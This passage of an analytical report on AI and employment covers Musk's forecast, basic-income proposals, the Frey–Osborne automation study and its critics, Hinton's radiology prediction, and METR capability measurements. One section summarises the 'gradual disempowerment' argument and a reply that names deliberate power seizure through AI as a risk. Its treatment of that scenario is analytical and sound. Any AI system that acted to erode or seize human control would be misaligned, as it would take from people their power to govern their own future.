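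Musk's views on money are harder to reconcile. If money will be irrelevant by 2036, nobody will need a cheque, and the "trillions in tax" he offered to pay in the same interview would be worthless. He may mean the cheques for the years before then. Even so, robots can make more cars and meals, but not more beachfront or original paintings, and people will need some way to decide who gets those. This is Keynes's problem of relative needs, but Musk's forecast leaves ten years to solve it, where Keynes's left a hundred.

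### Robots, money and politics

Work cannot become optional while people are still needed to lay pipes and lift patients. Hilotin lists what Musk's forecast depends on, including humanoid robots reliable and cheap enough for mass use, far more automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing power. Factories installed more than half a million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most are arms that repeat a programmed movement in a space arranged for them.

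Humanoids are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, and many went to laboratories, exhibitions and pilot projects. In one of the better-known trials, robots from the company Figure spent months at a BMW plant in South Carolina loading sheet-metal parts for welding. Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was still in development and not yet doing useful work in its factories on any real scale.

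If shipments doubled every year from the 2025 figure, makers would have produced about 27 million humanoids by the end of 2035, fewer than one for every hundred workers in the world. Each might do the work of several people by running day and night. Shipments could also grow faster, particularly if robots come to build robots, but they would have to grow much faster to make physical work optional by 2036. Simon's guess that people would keep work in rough surroundings the longest still looks right, and Musk's remark about the skilled trades makes the same point.

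The cost of the promised income can also be estimated. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of current economic output. A "high" income of, say, $60,000 a year would cost five times as much, or about half of output. For that to take only a tenth, the economy would have to grow fivefold. This would require growth of 1.6% a year over Keynes's century, but more than 17% a year over Musk's decade, a rate no large economy has ever sustained.

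When the automation commission reported in 1966, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The heads of today's AI companies are less reserved. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is known for forecasting large losses of office jobs, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and proposes first trying to slow it, for example with tax incentives for firms that keep their staff and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he suggests a universal basic income financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He fears an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, unemployment insurance would expand if unemployment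 reached 10%, and new taxes would fund replacement incomes if it rose far beyond that.

Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that by May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer thought fixed cash payments were enough on their own. He wanted citizens to own a share of AI's gains through public wealth funds or an allotment of computing power. A government can cut a payment in a bad year more easily than it can confiscate a share that people own. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump has also talked of "giving back something to the public".

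Under all of these proposals, somebody still has to vote for the taxes. The investor Vinod Khosla accepted Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reads this as a warning that producing abundance and sharing it are separate problems. The Ad Hoc Committee made the same point in its 1964 memorandum, and that point has held up better than the rest of the document.

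Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, down from a peak of about 58% around 1970. The figure excludes what the self-employed earn, and it does not show that AI caused the fall, since labour's share had been drifting down for decades before language models existed. But one would expect such a fall if machines were replacing labour, and a universal income would have to reverse its effects through taxation.

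### Losing influence without an uprising

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if robots did the work and everyone received an income. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has reasons to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content.

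AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes this dependence a little at a time. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and a firm or country that refuses falls behind its competitors. Governments come to draw their revenue from AI companies instead of wage earners, much as some oil states live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The losses then reinforce each other, because those who hold the wealth can shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws protect the wealth. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even though no machine has rebelled and no one chose the outcome. Butler described a similar takeover in 1863, but his machines treated people kindly because they still needed people to feed and repair them.

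If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a universal income is a weak safeguard, because its recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever pays it. Striking would achieve nothing, because nobody would need their labour. The claim that AI has no drive of its own does not answer this argument, which does not require AI to want anything.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the process is implausible if each AI system reliably does what its owner intends. People could then ask their own systems where events were heading and use them to defend their interests, and shareholders and voters would resist losing their power. He worries more that a few people will deliberately use AI to seize power. His reply is strong for people who own a good deal of capital but weaker for those whose only asset was a job. Owners who pause to ask their systems where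 events are heading may also lose out to competitors who don't.

Pensioners are another counterexample. They do no paid work, live largely on transfers and are among the most powerful voters in many democracies. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Both cases suggest that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still depends on its citizens' work. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had a population that was almost entirely retired.

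## Two forecasts of the 2010s: 47 percent of jobs, and the end of radiologists

Keynes, Simon and Musk put dates on the decline of work, but none of them had a method for working out which jobs would go. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, tried to develop one. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, scored 702 occupations and placed 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists. Enough time has passed to compare both forecasts with what happened.

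### The method behind the 47%

Economists had mostly expected computers to take over routine tasks, those that someone can write down as rules. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to write down this way. In 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that computers were no longer limited to tasks with written rules. Given enough data, they argued, machines could take over almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks": handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and persuading people.

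To measure the bottlenecks, Frey and Osborne picked nine ratings from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it needs. Three of the ratings concern dexterity and cramped working positions, two concern originality and the fine arts, and four concern social skills such as negotiating and caring for others. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

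They and a group of machine-learning researchers then read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought current computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only occupations they felt confident about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations labelled 1.

Next came a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label from the nine ratings. It gives each occupation a number *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those with a 1, and converts *f* into a probability:

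P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when *f* is 0 and about 0.88 when *f* is 2. Frey and Osborne let *f* depend on the ratings in a flexible, curved way, because a simple weighted sum matched the labels less well.

They tested the classifier on 100 random splits of the 70 occupations, each time training it on half and predicting the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labeled 1 and one labeled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. So the classifier could reproduce the group's opinions, but the test did not measure whether those opinions were right, since nobody could yet observe which occupations machines would take over.

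The classifier scored all 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of American jobs. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%. The high-risk group included most jobs in transport, office support and factory production, as well as cashiers and telemarketers.

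The 47% figure depends heavily on the cutoff of 0.7, because every job in an occupation that scores 0.71 counts towards it and no job in one that scores 0.69 does. Coelli and Borland found that a cutoff of 0.5 would have given 64%, and a cutoff of 0.9 would have given 31%.

They also doubt the labels. The group gave accountants and auditors a 1, although O\*NET lists interviewing staff and interpreting an organisation's performance among their tasks. The label looks less strange now that language models can read accounts and draft advice, but the question was about the equipment of 2013. The group also had to assume that the data existed, although gathering information is much of what such professionals do. Occupations needing more manual dexterity tended to get higher scores, the reverse of what one would expect if dexterity were a bottleneck.

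### How "could" became "will"

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and said they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Elsewhere in the paper they were less careful and suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

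Most retellings dropped the caveats. In 2015 Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC on a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. The title is about what will happen to a job, but the scores behind the tool were about what machines could do. In an article for general readers, Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most of the headlines about losing nearly half of all jobs back to Frey and Osborne's study. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, attacked the figure as "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed", using quotation marks although the words are not Frey and Osborne's.

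LeCun and Zador kept more of the original hedging in their essay against the *Terminator* story. They wrote that a study "predicts" that 47% of American jobs "may, in the long run, be displaced by AI". But they turned an estimate of technical potential into a prediction about displacement, and they left out robotics. They cited this overstated claim as one of the real risks from which talk of takeover distracts people. Their essay therefore does not rest on the claim that AI is a narrow tool, since a tool that displaced half the workforce would not be narrow.

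Frey and the Oxford Internet Institute, where he works, share the blame with journalists for the confusion over whether the 47% figure was a prediction. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction". But Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", and in 2023 the institute announced that the two had "predicted" the 47%.

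Osborne and Frey were also quick to treat a single example as proof. The group had marked waiters as safe from automation, but the classifier rated them as at risk. In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey said the classifier was right because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had opened. Eatsa closed its last restaurants the following year, and the United States still has around two million waiters.

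### Why another team got 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that machines take over tasks, while Frey and Osborne had treated whole occupations as automatable or not. People with the same job title may also do different tasks, so they used an OECD survey that asks individual workers what they do.

They first gave each American in the survey the Frey–Osborne score for that person's occupation. Because the survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, several scores could fit one person, so an iterative calculation gave the most weight to the most likely ones. They then estimated how the scores varied with people's reported tasks, education, income, sex and other characteristics, and used that relationship to calculate a new score for each surveyed worker in 21 countries. Keeping the 70% threshold, they found that 9% of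 American workers scored above it. The share ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

They explain the drop with examples. Bookkeeping clerks have a Frey–Osborne score of 98%, but only 24% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. Shop assistants score 92%, but only 4% of them work without either.

Osborne and Frey replied that the model was not really about tasks. It rates an accountant's job as safer from automation if the accountant earns more or has a doctorate in sociology, and they saw no reason why either should affect whether a machine can do the job. They also doubted that one truck driver's work differs much from another's. Where work does vary, firms can simplify it to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different work on different soils, but nearly all of them eventually worked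 with tractors.

Coelli and Borland criticize the 47% estimate, but they also reject the usual explanation of the 9%. They attribute the gap mainly to the survey's 39 broad occupational groups, which hide differences between occupations. If one group contains two equally common occupations with scores of 0.95 and 0.15, half of its workers are above the 0.7 threshold. A model that cannot tell the two occupations apart gives every worker a score of about 0.55. The share above the threshold then falls from half to zero, although neither the average risk nor what is known about machines has changed.

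This probably explains most of the gap. Arntz and colleagues did not ask experts to reassess what machines could do, and their scores derive from the same 70 labels. A later OECD study of the same type found 14% of jobs at high risk but another 32% between 50% and 70%, so many workers fell just below the high-risk cutoff. The objection that machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs is still a good one, but the 9% figure isn't a good measure of how much difference it makes.

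Arntz and colleagues did not regard even the 9% as a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and cheaper production creates demand for more workers. They expected people with few qualifications to bear most of the burden of adjusting.

### What employment did

American employment grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2023, or about 14% over the decade, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. ITIF pointed to 16 million extra jobs and an unemployment rate of 3.7%. These figures refute the headline version of the forecast, in which jobs vanish and leave mass unemployment, but they can't refute a claim about what machines are able to do. The forecast's "decade or two" also had years left.

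In 2019 the economist Wim Naudé used the same contrast, between the 47 percent forecast and historically low unemployment, to argue that the effect of AI was small. He gave four reasons in an essay republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht. AI spread slowly because few firms had enough data or could afford analysts, and some firms had people posing as bots. Progress was getting harder. Weak consumer demand made investment unprofitable. Researchers were putting most of their effort into vision systems for driverless cars, which were still not on the roads.

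Naudé described 2019 fairly, but most of those reasons held for only a few years. Firms could use ChatGPT without supplying data or analysts, and they could use it for many kinds of work. Generative AI, which produces text or images, has since spread faster than any earlier technology with comparable records, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Naudé allowed for unexpected progress but thought it would take "a different kind of AI", because machine learning only looks for patterns in data. But language models are also machine learning, and they learn by finding such patterns.

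A fairer test of the 2013 scores is whether high-scoring occupations did worse than low-scoring ones, which Coelli and Borland checked for 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a gap that could be due to chance. One high-risk occupation, personal care aides, nearly doubled from 1.1 million to more than 2 million. The scores predicted growth better when used in full than when split at a single cutoff. Occupations scoring near 1 grew six to seven percentage points less than those near 0, but most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for whether an occupation was routine. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, while all other broad groups grew by 11% or 12%. The older theory based on routine work, which Frey and Osborne had thought inadequate for the new technology, predicted those five years better than their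 classifier did.

The OECD checked its own risk estimates in the same way in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half, averaged across 21 countries. Total employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. Employment of food preparation assistants, the group at highest risk, grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Such estimates therefore had some success in identifying slow-growing occupations, but none in predicting that work would disappear.

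Ten years after their paper, Frey and Osborne revisited its bottlenecks to automation in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. In 2013 they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low risk. They now accepted that AI could handle many social tasks done remotely, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. Their new rule of thumb was that any task people can do remotely is potentially automatable. They still expected few machines in unstructured physical work, where mistakes can be fatal.

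Frey and Osborne did not expect widespread job losses from generative AI. They compared it with satellite navigation, which let drivers who did not know a city compete with those who did. When Uber arrived in an American city, the number of driving jobs did not fall, but drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10%. If AI similarly lets more people write or design adequately, experienced workers may keep their jobs but earn less, a harm that the 2013 scores could not measure.

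In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also predicted that larger models would bring little more without a major breakthrough, and that the systems of that year might already be near the limit. Models have since gone far beyond those systems. After overestimating in 2013 how soon machines would replace drivers and clerks, the two had underestimated how quickly software would improve at office work.

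### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the logic seemed compelling. Neural networks had become very good at recognising images, and radiologists look at images.

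Gans separates the prediction from the advice. The prediction about software was partly right. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, the FDA. These products spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. Clearance does not prove that a product outperforms a radiologist, and a typical product handles one kind of finding or one step of the work. But some save a lot of time. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a tool that saves a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image she examines.

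The advice was bad. The United States has a shortage of radiologists, and some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

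An American doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the loss of new radiologists would have begun in about 2021, and the shortage would now be much worse. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. These few cases can't explain a national shortage, but they show that a forecast about jobs can do harm even when no machine replaces anyone.

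The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now thinks he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but had the direction right. He says AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. Even if that is true, it describes AI helping radiologists, whereas in 2016 he had told people to stop training them.

### Three effects and a sum

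The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for workers. In the displacement effect, a machine does a task that a person used to do, so each unit of output needs less labour. The productivity effect raises demand for workers, because cheaper output lets customers buy more of it or spend what they save on other things, and both create work in tasks that machines do not do. The third effect is that automation can come with new tasks, in which people have the advantage.

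All three effects can occur in a radiology department. Software that measures a kidney displaces the person who used to measure it. If scans then take less time to read, the hospital can afford more of them, and each extra scan brings more of the work that software can't do. Someone must also choose the software, check its alarms and notice when it stops working properly on a new scanner. Only the displacement effect is certain. Frey and Osborne observe that most of the jobs Americans do today did not exist in 1940, but that no economic law guarantees new kinds of work.

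The first two effects can balance. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves the reading time. A case that used to take 60 minutes, 24 of them for reading, now takes 48, so the radiologist can handle 25% more cases in the same working day (60/48 = 1.25). If the number of cases also grows by 25%, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, and employment falls only if demand grows by less than that.

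If reading scans takes a share *s* of a radiologist's time and AI cuts reading time by a fraction *r*, each radiologist can handle 1/(1 − s × r) times as many cases. The table shows how much the number of cases must grow for employment to stay the same.

| Share of time spent reading | AI saves a quarter of it | AI saves half | AI saves all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 10% | 22% | 56% |
| 40% | 11% | 25% | 67% |
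| 90% | 29% | 82% | 900% |

The first row uses a measured figure from the Vancouver Workload Utilization Evaluation Study, published in 2013, which observed hospital radiologists at work and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. The 90% represents a radiologist who reads scans at home all day, and whose job is much more vulnerable to the same software. Arntz and colleagues' point was that one job title can cover both.

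The effect on employment also depends on how fast a tool spreads. If the number of cases grows by 2% a year, it takes about eleven years to rise by 25%. A tool that raises each radiologist's capacity by 25% would leave employment level if it spread through hospitals over those eleven years, but would cut it for a while if it spread in three. If AI raised capacity by that much over the decade to 2034, the predicted 5% growth in jobs would require 31% more cases, or about 2.8% more each year.

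The shortage of radiologists isn't good evidence for the productivity effect. CNN and Chicago Booth Review both connect the shortage with an ageing population, which needs more scans whether or not software reads them faster. Patients rarely ask for a scan because the reading has become cheaper, and an insurer often pays. Radiologists kept their jobs because demand for scans was rising anyway and the software saved only part of their time.

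In other occupations, demand has not grown enough to preserve jobs. Farming employed more than 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so the extra demand went to other industries and workers had to move to them. Frey and Osborne suspect that demand for articles and films is similarly limited, because making them cheaper and better does not give people more time to read or watch them.

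### Jobs as bundles

The calculation assumes that a radiologist still has to do the other 60% of the work. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that this is often so because the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together", according to a passage from their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* quoted in Chicago Booth Review.

A hospital could try to leave the detection of abnormalities to software and hire someone cheaper for everything else. But whoever judges how urgent a case is has to understand what is on the scan, and whoever signs the report is responsible for it. If that person has to look at the scan again to be sure, much of the saving disappears. When tasks are easy to separate, as when one clerk types figures that another has collected, a machine can take over one of them and the employer can reorganise or abolish the job around it. The effect of AI on a job therefore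 depends on how closely the remaining tasks are tied to the automated ones, as well as on the share of tasks AI can do.

This argument fails if AI can do the whole bundle. In the formula, *s × r* then approaches 1 and the number of cases one radiologist can handle grows without limit, so no plausible rise in demand would keep employment from falling. If AI does 90% of the work, each person can handle ten times as many cases, and at 99% a hundred times. The other two effects weaken too, because the extra scans would go to the machine, as would any new tasks it could learn. Garicano and colleagues' subtitle, *The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, assumes that some such work will remain. That was plainly true of image classifiers that could detect a tumour but not read a patient's notes or telephone a surgeon. It is less obvious for AI agents, which can already read notes and write reports.

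A job can also disappear without a machine that does everything the worker did. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, who climbed ladders to light gas street lamps. The first electric street lamps each had a switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Then cities began to control the lamps from substations and hardly needed lamplighters. Anyone who had asked which of the lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have thought the job safe, because nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder.

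In radiology, the equivalent would be a rule that lets software handle some scans from start to finish. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal, and passes the rest to a radiologist. No human reads those normal X-rays or signs the reports. How far hospitals extend this to other scans depends on how often the software misses something, and on whether regulators and insurers will accept a report that no doctor has signed.

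## Software and mathematics as tests of the claim that machine learning does only repetitive tasks

Hinton, Frey and Osborne expected software to take over more work than it did in the years that followed. Other specialists expected too little of the same kind of software, claiming that machine learning can do only limited, repetitive tasks. Programming and mathematics are good tests of this claim because each new problem differs from the last and a computer can often check the answer.

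### One network, one task

In 2017, Madeline Schiappa and Ethan Rudd, data scientists at the security company Sophos, put the claim in technical terms. In an article summarised in Sophos News' *Waiting for Skynet?*, they pointed out that a neural network trained to recognise objects cannot also recognise speech or drive a car. Researchers had trained single networks on several tasks, but this worked well only when the tasks were closely related, such as identifying a face and verifying one. Schiappa and Rudd thought networks would probably never handle very different tasks together unless someone discovered new learning algorithms.

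In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan applied the claim to jobs. He thought workers were at risk if their jobs involved "repetitive or well-defined procedures and a clear-cut goal", and much safer if they solved new problems in changing surroundings. He thought AI would probably make it possible to automate many or most of today's jobs, and that new ones would replace them. But he saw no progress towards a machine that could outperform people at every task it took up.

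Eric Siegel, who founded a series of machine-learning conferences, called the robot apocalypse a "ghost story". He argued that a network improves only where labelled examples show whether its last change helped. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after learning from 25,000 old questions and their answers. Nobody had labelled data for "talking like a person", so he concluded that the conversational computers of science fiction were out of reach.

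These were fair descriptions of the systems of the time. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, could not have played noughts and crosses. A network trained on one task and then on another usually lost the first skill, because the second round of training overwrote the weights from the first.

### How one model came to do many tasks

Siegel was right that nobody had labelled examples of conversation, but ordinary text can be used without labelling, because each word is the correct answer to the task of predicting it from the words before it. During training, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 1 for a probability of one half and 3 for a probability of one eighth. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights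 to lower the average penalty over trillions of words.

The text used to train a language model includes translated novels, chess commentaries and computer programs. The model can predict a translated page better by using the original, and a program better by keeping track of what the program does. The same weights therefore come to support many unrelated tasks, without a separate set of labelled examples for each.

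A model with only this training continues text, which isn't always useful. It may follow a question with more questions, because the web has many lists of questions. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to adjust the first model.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a human judge. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and the program accepts four. If each accepted answer scores 1 and each rejected answer scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common form of training then makes the steps in each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model the right steps. After many problems, the model more often does things that lead to correct answers,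 such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach.

In 2021, the World Economic Forum's *The term AI overpromises* described machine learning as "monkey see, monkey do" and argued that making a system built to imitate larger would never make it reason. Developers did make their models far larger, but they also rewarded them for correct results, so the essay may have been right that size alone was not enough.

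Developers then gave the models tools, so an agent could run its own program, read the error message and use that new information to try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the recent progress to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Schiappa and Rudd had asked for new learning algorithms, and whether these advances qualify depends partly on how the term is defined. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017, but the basic method of adjusting weights was decades old, and so was training by reward. Much of the change came from combining known methods on a far larger scale, which Schiappa and Rudd's article had given readers little reason to expect.

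### Measuring the length of a task

The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, of the same kind that Frey and Osborne used:

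P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

*P* is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *P* is 0.5. With a horizon of two hours and *b* at 0.6, a model would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model cannot get a long horizon by repeating a short task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another fault. Success on such tasks is direct evidence against the idea that machine learning handles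 only repetitive work.

| METR published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the rise is far larger than the earlier trend implied. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that pace a 50-minute horizon would have grown to only about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

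The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

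The same multiple on METR's scale can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent growth is more impressive because it came on the harder part of the scale.

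Even people who follow these measurements closely have struggled to predict them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that guess was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 27-hour horizon measured in November, on a new set of tasks, was close to her first guess.

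Another test measures whether agents can improve on original research. Researchers at Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code containing each paper's main contribution, and gave agents five hours without internet access to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 28 papers. Some of the papers may have been in the model's training data, but recalling them would only have let it match the published code.

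### Mathematical results of autumn 2026

According to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours in September by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard a basic logic problem called 3-SAT is. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. In early December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample from another internal model.

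Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if he is right, developing a method into a complete proof is not a repetitive task.

The narrow-tool claim is about what machines can do. Defending it by saying that the agents only tried a vast number of mechanical steps would turn it into a claim about how machines do it. Siegel himself remarked that whatever a computer can do soon comes to look mundane. But mathematicians and programmers whose work a machine can do are no better off because its steps were mechanical.

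These problems do share one feature with the work Kaplan describes as at risk, a clear-cut goal. A proof is either valid or not, and software can check one written in a formal language line by line. Checking is important because results can contain errors. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

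### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Much of a programmer's work is also hard to check automatically, because a program can pass every test and still be a poor addition to a project.

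The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around this problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote. They set out what would make them accept or reject a change, including its design, style and tests. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others are scored on a weighted list of criteria.

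Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. Some criteria cover things the instructions leave out, such as fixing a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code when the request mentions it in only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% on the previous version to 26.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in Anthropic's own comparison. These are average scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would accept nearly half of the changes. Cognition says models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

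METR's November update included tasks that depend even more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People still do this work better, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

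Success rates on ordinary work inside the AI companies are lower than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This puts the agents' horizon on real assignments at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate rather than from better models.

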